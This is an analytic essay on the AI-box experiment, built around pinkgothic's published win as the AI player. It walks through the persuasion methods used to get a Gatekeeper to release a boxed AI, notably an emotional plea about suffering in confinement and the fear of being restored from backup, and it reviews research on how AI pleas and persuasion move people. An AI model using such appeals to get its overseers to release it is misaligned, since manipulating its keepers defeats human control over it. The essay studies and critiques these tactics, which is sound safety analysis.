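# pinkgothic's "How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)": a published account of talking a way out of the box

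## What is the AI-box experiment?

The AI-box experiment is a game that two people play over text chat. The AI player takes the part of an artificial intelligence locked inside a computer, and the Gatekeeper alone decides whether to release it. The AI player has a couple of hours to persuade the Gatekeeper, who only has to keep refusing and is usually certain at the start that they will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), devised the game in 2002 to settle an argument about AI safety. He won it twice that year and would not tell anyone how. Most later winners also kept their methods private. However, *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015) includes the chat logs of a game that pinkgothic, a user of the rationality and AI discussion site LessWrong, won as the AI player.

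### The argument behind the game

The argument behind the AI-box experiment predates the experiment itself. In October 2000 James Rogers proposed on a mailing list that the builders of an AI put hard limits on its resources until they had safeguards ready. He thought such an AI would still be extremely useful, and that it would have to obey the same laws of physics as everyone else. Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, answered that a machine markedly smarter than its keepers could simply persuade them to let it out, and even more easily if its pleas reached the public. He found it hard to picture a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up while it begged for nothing more than monitored access to a web browser. Its owners could cut it off from all communication, but then it would be useless to them.

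The proposal Rogers was defending is now called boxing, or containment, and means keeping an AI from affecting the world except through a narrow, monitored channel. Fabulich's space heater illustrates the main difficulty, which is that the AI is useless without the channel but can use it to argue with people. Even an Oracle AI, a boxed AI that people use only to answer questions, has this problem because someone still has to read its answers.

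Many who favoured boxing planned to keep the AI in the box until it convinced them that it was Friendly, so the same conversation would test its safety and give it a way out. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by Yudkowsky, uses the capitalised word for a benevolent AI, meaning one whose aims agree with human values, whatever its manner. As pinkgothic explains, such an AI need not be particularly useful to mankind or make a good friend. A warm tone in a chat window is poor evidence of Friendliness, since a hostile AI could adopt the same tone.

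In *AI-Box Experiments*, the 6 July message announcing his first two games, Yudkowsky (2002) presents the disagreement as a dialogue. The first speaker wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware that can communicate only with its original programmers. The second agrees that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but says a transhuman AI, which thinks faster and better than people, would make its keepers want to release it, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker doesn't see how talk alone could do this, since one can always say no. The second then proposes a bet in which they talk for two hours in a private chat channel. The first speaker may make any resolution beforehand, as firmly as he likes, and gets 10 dollars if he holds out.

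The bet tests the first speaker's reasoning that, because he cannot imagine an argument that would move him, no such argument exists. The AI player does not have to be transhuman to refute this. If an ordinary person can persuade a confident Gatekeeper, then being unable to imagine a persuasive argument was no protection, and a stronger mind should presumably do at least as well. If the AI player loses, that shows only that one person could not do it that evening. This is convenient for Yudkowsky's side of the argument, because wins support it and losses barely weaken it.

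Colin Hales, on the mailing list, questioned the point of the exercise, objecting that an AI able to understand its jailer that well would never have been confined. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, mostly agreed, but he expected people to respond by proposing a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or an AI that had learned about the world before it was confined. He thought these proposals would be moot if one could show that humans could not keep the AI in. His position is stronger than the one many people who worry about AI now hold. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, for instance, allows that boxing may add some degree of safety.

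### The rules of 2002

Yudkowsky and his first two opponents agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment. He explained that he had already followed the AI player's rules voluntarily, and that he wished he had thought of the Gatekeeper's rules sooner.

The AI player may promise or threaten anything inside the story but nothing outside it. For example, the AI character can offer the Gatekeeper "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but the player cannot offer 100 dollars or send thugs. The only real money involved is the handicap, which the AI player pays if the Gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box. Without real bribes or threats, the AI player can influence the Gatekeeper only through the text.

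The Gatekeeper must also release the AI voluntarily. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. Nor does it count if the Gatekeeper accepts the blueprint of a nanotechnological factory or grants a supposedly input-only internet connection, though a real AI could use either to escape. In this respect, the AI player has a harder task than a real AI, which could escape through the Gatekeeper's carelessness even if the Gatekeeper never decided to release it.

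In return, the Gatekeeper has to stay and talk. The Gatekeeper may not turn away from the terminal to listen to classical music for two hours, or arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed the moment it argues for its freedom. Unless the AI player concedes, the AI cannot lose before the minimum time is up. Yudkowsky also ruled out using demands or delays to avoid the conversation. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say the AI has provided one, and both players must treat it as real. If the Gatekeeper asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can skip ahead a week in a single line and resume the conversation.

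This keeps the conversation going but makes the game less realistic. A sensible keeper would want a week to think, but a week in the game gives the player no actual time to think. Evidence is handled unrealistically too, because the AI player supplies the result of every test that the Gatekeeper runs on the AI, including any inspection of its source code. The rule assumes that an advanced AI could doctor what its keepers see. The AI player may also invent the history of how the AI was built. The Gatekeeper can ignore all of this and may simply reply, "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out."

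The experiment has one Gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI. Yudkowsky conceded that where security was lax, a real AI might do better to persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone, but the dispute was about a person entitled to decide and determined to refuse. The Gatekeeper may make the AI answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but may not consult real friends or insist on a simulated committee. By default, the Gatekeeper's character knows the AI project intimately and understands the general debate about advanced AI at least as well as the person playing the part. Yudkowsky suggested variants for other people to try, including committees and Gatekeepers who have the physical means to free the AI but no right to do so.

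The Gatekeeper has the stronger position, although the AI player is free of the ethical limits that usually govern persuasion and may lie about anything. Even a telephone call vouching for the AI's honesty could be a tactic. Under the 2002 rules, the Gatekeeper may resist with logic or illogic, refuse to give a reason, or drop out of character, provided that the conversation continues until the minimum time has passed. The Gatekeeper also has the final say in any dispute over the rules. When Michael Wiik called the protocol ridiculous because the AI player might lie even in agreeing to it, Yudkowsky replied on 7 July that such a lie would gain nothing. The AI player wins only if the Gatekeeper personally announces, "I let the AI out", and so cannot cheat without the Gatekeeper's consent. Getting that consent would itself be informative.

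In theory, the Gatekeeper can always win by typing "no" for two hours. Yudkowsky admitted that the game was not meant to be fair, and said that finding out one side had no chance would also be an answer.

### Yudkowsky's five games

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell with a handicap of 10 dollars, and Russell let him out. In July he played David McFadzean for 20 dollars, and McFadzean let him out too. McFadzean had known about Russell's defeat but did not think it proved anything, and he had remained convinced that nothing could persuade him.

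Yudkowsky's policy at the time was to play only against people who seriously proposed to box a transhuman AI and said they could not imagine how it would persuade them to let it out. He later relaxed this policy because people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. They seemed to him more curious than convinced, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then played three more games. Carl Shulman let him out, but Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky stopped after the second loss because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

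That makes three wins in five, which is remarkable for a game that the Gatekeeper can win by typing one word, but both defeats came when a release would have cost the Gatekeeper serious money. Twenty dollars is little deterrent. A much later Gatekeeper, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, dismissed it as an irrelevant amount for a well-off software engineer. People may hold out better when giving in is expensive, or Wallace and Alex may just have been more stubborn than the others. Shulman gave in although the stakes in his game were also high, and five games against five different people are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

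The transcripts might have helped, but nobody outside the games has them. Under the 2002 rules, neither player may ever reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. When someone asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied on 9 July 2002 that he did not want everyone looking them over and saying, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He thought that if believers in the box did not know what had happened to the Gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He has said only that there was no especially clever trick, and that he did not bribe his opponents or otherwise break the spirit of the test.

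His reason for secrecy has some merit. Readers of a transcript would judge the argument by whether it works on them, even though it worked on one particular person and the AI would have argued differently with someone else. But secrecy also makes it harder to rule out less flattering explanations. Pinkgothic reports that some people suspected the Gatekeeper had merely agreed that a win for the AI would be good publicity for the dangers of AI. One commenter on pinkgothic's post thought that Yudkowsky chiefly enjoyed the mystery, and pointed out that publishing a log makes an escape seem far more plausible than withholding it does. In 2002, Hal Finney had proposed a partial remedy, which was to let outsiders question the Gatekeeper in public before the game and press on him the reasons for keeping the AI in, so that everybody could see how firm he was at the start. This would have made a change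 of mind more impressive, but it would not have explained why he changed it.

Yudkowsky sometimes called the game an experiment, but he described what it yields as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide, by their own philosophy of science, whether that is better than no evidence. It does seem better, if only because the claim under attack was so sweeping. Anyone who holds that no words could ever move a resolute Gatekeeper has to explain why Russell and McFadzean gave in. But the five games are close to useless for estimating how often Gatekeepers give in, or for working out why.

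### The Tuxedage ruleset

Other people took up the game, and in 2013 one of them, Tuxedage, changed the rules. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's version let a Gatekeeper type "k" after every statement without reading it, or browse Facebook and chat with others during the session. The Tuxedage ruleset bans both. Tuxedage thought the one-letter replies went against the spirit of the experiment and found that multitasking broke players' immersion in the fiction.

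A Gatekeeper who has to read each line and answer it properly has little to focus on except the AI's story. After an hour or so, stepping out of the role can begin to feel like breaking a rule. This helps the AI player, because a flat, bored "no" is still allowed and would win the game, but the Gatekeeper now finds it harder to say.

Tuxedage knew the value of immersion. He described a tactic of last resort that depended on making the Gatekeeper lose their sense of reality, so he first had to spend time drawing them into the fiction. Still, the ban on disengaging can be defended as realistic, since nobody would build an Oracle AI in order to ignore its answers. It is harder to defend applying the ban only to the Gatekeeper. In a 2022 LessWrong thread, *AI box experiment: are people still interested?*, a commenter objected that the AI player doesn't have to stay engaged, and so could win by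 replying at random intervals until the Gatekeeper gave up out of boredom.

The revised rules are also stricter about secrecy. They make it a "hard rule" that nothing from inside the game reaches the public unless both players, and especially the AI player, consent. pinkgothic played under the Tuxedage ruleset and had their Gatekeeper's explicit permission to publish. pinkgothic had also assumed that Yudkowsky would disapprove, until they wrote to him and found they had misread him.

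## How did pinkgothic win?

Pinkgothic expected to lose. They did not consider themselves a rationalist or a persuasive arguer, and thought they gave in too easily to what other people wanted. After reading the rules, they were convinced they would fail as a Gatekeeper and were curious to find out how. They arranged to play one session in each role, because the AI player's role is more taxing and it seemed fair to take a turn at it. The session with pinkgothic as Gatekeeper never took place.

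Pinkgothic did bring one relevant skill, freeform roleplay over IRC (Internet Relay Chat), where people improvise characters by typing to each other. They spent much of their free time on it and often preferred it when their own characters lost. Their Gatekeeper, who appears in the logs as Tarwedge, had roleplayed with pinkgothic for several years. The two apparently played in the spring of 2015, and pinkgothic had no stake in the result beyond the novelty of the experiment.

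### Preparation

Pinkgothic first had to give the AI a motive. They did not want to play a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that pursues only a basic production goal, and they had no plans to destroy the world or improve it. They settled on a visceral desire to escape confinement. The character was also a Friendly AI that wanted to help mankind. Pinkgothic did not tell Tarwedge this because it was irrelevant to the outcome, but it helped pinkgothic answer consistently.

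To learn about human biases they bought two e-books, one of them *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of Yudkowsky's essays. Both annoyed them, but they kept reading Yudkowsky's, mainly to stay in the mood of someone eager for a way out. About a day before the game they drafted their arguments and planned how to connect them as a story. The draft included some personal information about Tarwedge for emergencies, but they never used it and think it would have backfired. On the day, they put a lamp, pillows, blankets and a bottle of Coke in a closet and played from inside it. The closet was too comfortable to make anyone feel desperate, but it kept distractions away.

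Pinkgothic prepared less than Tuxedage, who in 2013 had won as the AI against a Gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Tuxedage researched his opponent's personality and reasoning, scripted 30 to 40 lines of attack, and estimated how long each would take, expecting to get through seven or eight at most. Pinkgothic had one main argument and many routes to it. They told Tarwedge afterwards that the draft had "goto endgame" everywhere, a reference to the programming command that jumps to another part of a program, so almost anything the AI said could lead to the same place. Their plan for the endgame itself was basically "improvise; panic".

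Tarwedge's internet connection was so poor that evening that pinkgothic assumed the game was off and started to wind down. When he did get through, they scrambled back into character, fearing they would never manage it again if they postponed. They later thought this had put them at a serious disadvantage.

Before starting, the players agreed on a scenario that pinkgothic proposed. Tarwedge would play the head of the project that had created the AI. He had not built it, but his employees were competent, trusted his judgement completely, and had left it to him to decide whether the AI was a threat. Nobody knew whether it was Friendly or how capable it was. Tarwedge confirmed that he had both the right and the ability to release it. He said he was playing because he did not think the AI could win if the Gatekeeper did the job properly, and because he wanted to test how well he could hold to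 his position.

### Two hours of questions

Pinkgothic suggested that Tarwedge speak first, since an AI could not know that anyone had sat down at the terminal. Tarwedge wanted a clean log, so he did this in a quiet public channel, which pinkgothic had joined only so that he could see they were back. Pinkgothic was not logging that channel and, caught by surprise, forgot to start.

Tarwedge then asked question after question, so that the AI could hardly get a word in. Although the rules did not require it, pinkgothic felt obliged by their commitment to the role to answer him, and spent about two hours trying to do so while steering towards their prepared arguments. By Tuxedage's standards, Tarwedge was winning. Tuxedage advises Gatekeepers to play much as Tarwedge did, by asking questions, directing the conversation and giving half-hearted replies to anything difficult, and he warns AI players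 not to get drawn into the Gatekeeper's pace.

Pinkgothic also let their main argument slip almost at once. They were nervous and not yet immersed, and they had the AI admit that its first motivation was to get out. The AI explained that it had enough storage to last for years but felt cramped, because it knew how to interact with a world it could barely sense. Pinkgothic was sure they had ruined their chances. They later thought the slip had helped, because Tarwedge had already heard a gentler version of the argument before the full one came. A sudden appeal to suffering in the third hour might have jolted him out of the fiction.

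The AI next tried to build some trust and kept reminding Tarwedge that the decision was his. To keep him from becoming distant and scornful, pinkgothic had the AI insist that it made no sense to refuse even to consider its case. Tarwedge responded by treating the AI as a prototype. Pinkgothic supposes he meant to hurt its self-esteem, which didn't work because pinkgothic was happy to play a humble AI. But treating it as a prototype gave Tarwedge a comfortable distance from the conversation and let him keep setting the pace.

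The AI then said that Tarwedge might have created it just for the pleasure of keeping it boxed, but that it would assume he was ethical unless he gave it evidence to the contrary. Tarwedge picked up on the word "ethical" and began presenting himself as unethical. Pinkgothic never worked out why, but suspected he was building towards a logical conclusion that he did not reach. At one point pinkgothic asked to return to their own subject. When the AI asked what features would make it a sapient creature deserving his ethical respect, Tarwedge replied that his concept of ethics was irrelevant, since the point of the exercise was to read its responses. He then tried to catch it in an ethical contradiction. Pinkgothic, who does not consider theoretical ethics a strong point, dodged most of his questions.

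At 18:30, Tarwedge said in a private message that Windows 8 would force his computer to restart in 13 minutes. He connected to the channel on his phone so that he could keep playing.

Around this time, pinkgothic insisted on discussing whether it would be sensible to let the AI out. Tarwedge was evasive about this too, but when the AI returned to its complaint that confining it was cruel, he started to argue the point. For the first time in the session, pinkgothic was setting the pace. The conversation also sped up. Going by the line numbers pinkgothic cites from the log, the players took an hour and 40 minutes to reach roughly line 122, then covered about as many lines again in the remaining 50 minutes.

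During this exchange, pinkgothic declared that the AI had supplied a proof without writing one out, which the rules allow the AI player to do. The proof stood for the contents of two books pinkgothic had mentioned earlier, Robert H. Frank's *Passions Within Reason* and *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. They joked to Tarwedge that they hadn't felt like typing out both books. Afterwards they regretted the word "proof", which was too strong for what either book contains, but they did not think it had affected the result.

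### The closing argument

Once Tarwedge was arguing about cruelty, pinkgothic extended the complaint in a way he had not met before. In outline, the argument has three steps:

1. Confining a sapient creature to its equivalent of sensory deprivation is cruel, and it wears the creature down until it thinks less well.
2. If the creature is purely digital, its keepers could perhaps avoid the loss of performance by restarting it from a backup.
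3. A restarted AI would not remember its earlier runs, so it cannot know whether its keepers have already done this, and it has little reason left to trust them.

In the game, these steps came out as mounting panic. The AI was unsure how long it could stand its imprisonment. It warned that it might become useless, because the failsafes that kept it friendly would torture it for as long as it stayed in the box. Then the second step seemed to occur to it in the middle of a speech: "You could just restore me from backup. Did you already do that?" It swore, collected itself, and recalled that Tarwedge had asked for its trust, so without further evidence it would assume that he was not that cruel. It begged him to say that it was the first iteration of the program and was not reliving the same day with no memory of the others. Finally, it asked whether it would really be too strong a concession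 to tell it to calm down and that nobody was trying to torture it.

A Gatekeeper who heard only the first step could offer a practical solution, restoring the AI whenever it deteriorates. Pinkgothic had the AI think of this solution itself and treat it as worse than the original confinement. After that, Tarwedge could offer only his word, because the AI had no memory to check it against.

However, the argument has large gaps as a case for release. It assumes that the AI is sapient and can suffer, but Tarwedge had only the AI's word for either. It gives no reason to think the AI is safe. It also doesn't follow that he had to let the AI out, because he could have tried to make its confinement less miserable. Pinkgothic concedes that one can answer the argument by proposing other solutions, and says they can think of countless ones, but doubts they would remember any in a live game.

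Right after asking for reassurance, the AI suggested that Tarwedge might be "a laughing sadist" enjoying its distress. Pinkgothic was again sure they had ruined their chance of winning. Tarwedge had played plenty of sadistic characters, and could have accepted the accusation and ended the appeal to his conscience. Pinkgothic spent several minutes dreading that he would. But he only asked more questions, which seemed to pinkgothic clumsier and less connected than his earlier ones, and then let the AI out.

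Pinkgothic did not believe they had won and stared at the screen for about a minute, wondering whether Tarwedge had made a typing error, until he sent a drawn-out expletive by private message. Tarwedge later explained that he had aimed to run down the clock, and had briefly considered persuading the AI to stay in the box "for double victory points". Another Gatekeeper, Tuxedage, won that way in 2013 by persuading an AI player called Fjoelsvider to concede after 80 minutes of a two-hour game. Tarwedge thought his mistake had been to discuss release at all.

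### What the Gatekeeper believed before and after

Pinkgothic asked Tarwedge a set of questions before and after the game. The questions came from Tuxedage, who had asked SoundLogic the same ones in 2013, so readers can compare the answers of two Gatekeepers who lost.

| The Gatekeeper's estimate of the chance that... | Tarwedge, before | Tarwedge, after | SoundLogic, before | SoundLogic, after |
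|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone creates a general AI this century | 30% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| an Oracle AI would beat him | 25% | 90% | 30% | 99–100% |
| an Oracle AI would beat the average person | 80% | 100% | 70% | 99–100% |
| this AI player would beat him | 0% | – | 1%, then 10% | – |
| this AI player would beat the average person | – | 75% | – | 90% |

The last two rows concern different opponents, so they don't show Tarwedge raising a single estimate from 0 to 75 percent. He gave pinkgothic no chance because he intended to keep the AI in the box by any means. He never estimated beforehand pinkgothic's chances against an average person, whom he already considered far easier to beat than himself. SoundLogic raised his own estimate from 1 to 10 percent after hearing stories about Tuxedage's previous games.

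The change in the second row is the easiest to justify. If a nervous amateur who thought they were losing could get past Tarwedge, he had good reason to expect that a capable machine would too. It is less clear why the game changed his mind about whether anyone will build a general AI this century. SoundLogic at least explained why he had become more optimistic that Yudkowsky would create one. Tuxedage had taught him more about how people work, and so about how Yudkowsky thinks. Tarwedge's increase may only show how shaken he was. Both men gave their second answers to the person who had just beaten them, and one evening is far too little evidence for an estimate of 100 percent for the average person.

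### Does the win count?

After the game, pinkgothic felt like a fraud. They had managed something that had puzzled people on LessWrong when Yudkowsky did it, and concluded that they must have cheated without knowing it. The feeling took a few days to fade, and went away completely only when a colleague, Alexandra (known as pixie), reviewed the session shortly before a LessWrong gathering in Berlin that June.

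Pixie found no reason to disqualify the win, but the agreed scenario bothered her. Tarwedge, the Gatekeeper, was told that his staff were competent. This suggested that they could build software that worked as they intended, which may have made him more willing to trust the AI. She doubted that this had decided the game, and she upheld the result.

Her objection has some merit, because the AI claimed in its closing argument that its failsafes kept it friendly. Tarwedge could not check this, but he had already accepted that competent people had built the AI. A commenter in *AI box experiment are people still interested* says the underlying problem is that the rules don't separate the facts of the setting from the AI character's lies. Alexei, a Gatekeeper who defeated Tuxedage in another game, had worried beforehand about how much of the backstory the AI player could create.

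This is mostly a complaint about the rules. Pinkgothic could have exploited the rules more, but asked for Tarwedge's agreement and left open whether the AI was Friendly. Pinkgothic and pixie both came to think the rules should supply a neutral setting.

Collusion is another possibility. Tuxedage tried to rule it out in his own game by playing a stranger, who lost 40 dollars by giving in, and by having a previous opponent read the logs. Pinkgothic played an old roleplaying partner, and their reviewer was a colleague. But anyone can read their logs, which show the Gatekeeper obstructing the AI for most of the session. The AI player also looks disorganised, which makes staging seem less likely.

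The logs are incomplete, however. Tarwedge recorded the channel for as long as he could, and the two players rebuilt the missing part from memory soon afterwards. His computer was due to restart at about 18:43, just as he was starting to argue about release, so the gap probably falls in the decisive part of the game. Both players agreed on the reconstruction, which is some protection against invention, but its exact wording may not be reliable.

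The timing is also a problem, though pinkgothic does not list it among their caveats. At 16:48 they said they would lose if Tarwedge had not released the AI by 19:18, and invited him to point this out when the time came. By their own account, he released it after two hours and 32 minutes, at about 19:20, so on a literal reading pinkgothic had already lost.

There are reasons not to take it so literally. The players spent the first two minutes deciding who should begin and where, and if the clock starts after that, the release came almost exactly at the deadline. Yudkowsky's 2002 rules also allow a game to continue past the agreed time if the AI can get the Gatekeeper to keep talking. The Tuxedage ruleset probably kept this allowance, although pinkgothic's announcement was stricter. Tarwedge also never claimed the victory. He had spent the evening trying to use up the time, but in the same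 minute as the expletive he admitted that he had not thought to check the clock.

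## Why did the Gatekeeper give in, and would others?

Pinkgothic's post offers four explanations for the release. Tarwedge was absorbed in his role, he was more compassionate than he let on, he started arguing about release when he could have refused to discuss it, and by the end he was too confused to remember his reasons for refusing. These explanations could all be true, but most of the evidence for them is pinkgothic's interpretation of Tarwedge, an old friend.

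### What happened to Tarwedge

Pinkgothic realised only after the session that Tarwedge's stream of questions had hurt him as well as helped him. Asking them in character got him invested in being the Gatekeeper, which made it hard to step out of the role. When computer trouble forced a restart, he had a decent excuse to stop but carried on by phone, which fits this explanation. But he announced the restart out of character, so he could presumably have stepped out of the role to say no as well.

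The evidence for compassion is more personal. Pinkgothic had roleplayed with Tarwedge for years and knew him as stubborn, with little interest in social convention, but also as very compassionate and clever at hiding it. Their judgement deserves some weight. Compassion might even explain why he kept presenting himself as unethical, since he may have been trying to discourage appeals to his conscience. But Tarwedge never mentions pity in the remarks that pinkgothic quotes. Pinkgothic also admits feeling absurdly relieved when he released the AI, because they no longer had to question his capacity for compassion. They were treating his decision as evidence of the same compassion that they use to explain it.

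The best-supported explanation for why Tarwedge gave in is his own, that he started arguing. He said he had got "so wrapped up in the fact I'd slipped" into discussing release. The slip seems to have hurt him by giving him a position to defend and then distracting him while he defended it. Tuxedage had warned Gatekeepers in 2013 that the more they try to defend their position, the further into a corner the AI drives them.

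With some hedging, pinkgothic describes Tarwedge's confusion as a feeling that he had run out of arguments or lost his way back to them. During the game, pinkgothic noticed only that his last questions were clumsier. The cause may simply have been missing notes. Tarwedge mentioned that he had kept a running notepad until the restart, so he seems to have gone into the hardest part of the conversation without it.

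Tarwedge's confusion explains why he stopped arguing better than it explains why he let the AI out. The rules didn't require him to have a good reason for refusing, and Tuxedage reminds Gatekeepers that "illogic is on your side". Tarwedge may have felt that he ought to give way once he had no answer left. Many people feel this way in ordinary arguments, usually to their credit.

Besides telling Gatekeepers to set the pace, Tuxedage advises them to commit in advance to refusing whatever happens, which Tarwedge had done. But Tuxedage also advises them to break character if the AI's attacks begin to work, resist any sympathy or empathy, and never play against a friend. Tuxedage thinks a friend knows the Gatekeeper better, can tailor the arguments to him, and arouses more empathy.

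In this game the tailoring probably mattered little, because pinkgothic never used the personal information they had prepared. The friendship did help, because pinkgothic drew on their real trust in Tarwedge to give the AI some tentative trust in him, which he then had to live up to or disappoint. Pinkgothic still thinks he would make a great Gatekeeper in real life, where he would have time to step away and consult other people.

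### The plea as an argument

With that kind of time, a Gatekeeper could write the AI's plea out as premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI can suffer.
2. Confinement makes it suffer.
3. One must not inflict such suffering.
4. Therefore the Gatekeeper must release it.

The first premise is hard to check even outside a game. When an animal avoids injury or shows stress, the best explanation is often that it feels something. This inference is much weaker for an AI that learned to imitate people, because it can produce the behaviour without the feeling. An eloquent plea is therefore poor evidence for the premise. Caviola (2025) discusses this difficulty, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem, in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*. Caviola also warns that an AI with bad aims could convince people that it is sentient, meaning capable of good or bad experiences,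 to gain freedom and power.

According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), experts widely agree that current chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive. The public is less sure. In the Polish survey *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 1,736 people rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74 percent gave it at least a minimal amount, which is a low bar. In the experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 people imagined future systems indistinguishable from humans, and on average they rated even these about as conscious as an ant. But the ratings varied widely, with some very high, and they rose when participants formed an emotional connection with the AI. So most people might reject the first premise in a poll, and some would still accept it from an AI they had come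 to like.

DefectiveAlgorithm, a commenter on pinkgothic's post, had a sharper objection. They thought it extremely implausible that even an AI far cleverer than any human would be sentient unless somebody deliberately made it so, and that a sentient AI was vastly more likely than a non-sentient one to be unfriendly. The second claim is more damaging to the plea, because if it is true, every sign that the AI can suffer is also a sign that it is dangerous. But DefectiveAlgorithm gave no argument for it. Another commenter, entirelyuseless, replied only that people who think this way are exceptional and so unlikely to determine whether an AI gets out, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection.

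The second premise assumes that a machine would respond to isolation as humans do. Sensory deprivation distresses people, but an artificial mind may not need stimulation as they do, even if it can suffer in other ways. The AI in the game also blamed its failsafes for part of its misery. If that was true, its design was partly at fault, and the scenario had given Tarwedge a competent staff who could have investigated.

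Many people would accept some version of the third premise. The survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked how much various capacities contribute to an entity's deserving moral consideration. For valenced experience (experience that feels good or bad), 67 percent of 525 AI researchers and 62 percent of 767 members of the public answered "moderately" or "a great deal". But an entity can deserve moral consideration without deserving whatever it asks for.

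At the LessWrong gathering in Berlin, several people told pinkgothic that the plea would not sway a pure consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results. Such a person would weigh the AI's suffering against the chance that it is hostile. If releasing it carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected loss would be eight million lives, and the misery of one mind could hardly outweigh that.

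Pinkgothic accepts the point but thinks that most people do not reason like this in practice. Pinkgothic identifies as a deontologist first, judging acts by duties and prohibitions, and as a consequentialist only as a fallback. This is a plausible account of how people think but a weaker defence of the argument, since a deontologist can also recognise a duty not to expose everybody else to a catastrophe. That duty is easier to forget when the AI is begging in the chat window and everybody else is absent.

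Consequentialists may also be less safe than the Berlin visitors supposed. A commenter on Tuxedage's post pointed out that nobody can add up all the consequences of keeping an AI in or letting it out. The AI will mention only the bad consequences of keeping it in and the good consequences of letting it out. A Gatekeeper who multiplies each one by its probability and adds them up will eventually open the box, whereas someone who had never learned to calculate that way would have ignored them. Pinkgothic's AI could have made this kind of argument from its fear that it had been restarted before, because each forgotten run would add suffering to the total.

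Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless release is the only remedy. That assumption is the weakest part of the plea, and the only part that pinkgothic feels able to answer. A Gatekeeper could offer the AI more to read, more company or a simulated world to explore, or could pause it while engineers examined the failsafes. The AI, having said that it was afraid of being turned off, might well object to being paused and would have a reason to distrust its keeper, but that wouldn't give the keeper a reason to trust it.

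### Would others give in?

Although the argument is bad, entirelyuseless thought it would work. They said they would never have released the AI if they were worried about its friendliness, but that somebody would once people were talking to a sentient being that did not seem obviously evil. No experiment has tested this with a dangerous system, but researchers have tested some of the factors involved.

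In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The participants then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will.

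The researchers also varied the robot's manner. It joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. This had no significant effect on whether they switched it off, but it did affect how long they hesitated first. When the robot objected, participants who had met the businesslike version waited about 14 seconds on average, and those who had met the chatty version waited about 6. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's objection clashed with the impression people had already formed of it. Pinkgothic, by contrast, credited their early slip with preparing Tarwedge for the full plea. These explanations could both be right, since the first is about how long people hesitated and the second is about why Tarwedge gave in.

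The plea moved some people, but 30 of the 43 who heard it still switched the robot off. Those who spared it gave up nothing and only had to leave a button alone, while Tarwedge had to do something he had resolved not to do. The robot was also harmless, so the experiment could not show whether pity outweighs fear.

*Moral Concern for AI* tested whether people would give up a small bonus to avoid "harming" a chatbot. 498 Americans played three rounds of a game with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in each round they could earn the bonus by harming it. The chatbot vividly described its suffering when they did and thanked them when they didn't. On average they harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds, so they passed up the money slightly more often than they took it, although they generally doubted that AIs can suffer. An earlier version with 394 participants, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, used an older model. Caviola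 reports that the average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 out of 100 before the game to 15.1 after it.

This helps to explain why the plea seems to have affected Tarwedge even though he knew that no AI was suffering and that he was typing to a friend. If people will spare a chatbot that they believe feels almost nothing, then compassion may not depend on the first premise, and a Gatekeeper who rejects it on reflection may still act as though it were true. But the game put only a few pence at stake, not a catastrophe, and nobody playing it had to worry about what the chatbot would do if they were kind to it. Caviola also cautions that the interactions were brief and artificial, and thinks that more immersive conditions might have a greater effect on what people believe. The AI-box experiment is certainly more immersive.

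A real AI might also be much more persuasive than pinkgothic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants in total. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

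The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and accurate and inaccurate ones persuaded people about equally well. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Pinkgothic lacked this advantage. They could barely type fast enough to keep up with Tarwedge's questions, and their closing speech appealed to his conscience and contained hardly any facts. An AI could presumably make the same appeal and also supply the facts.

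Still, these participants had not committed to holding out as a Gatekeeper does, they were talking to strangers, and they could lose at most a pound. About half of those who began by opposing the policy still did not support it after talking to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ when the stakes are higher or when people already know and trust the persuader, as Tarwedge did.

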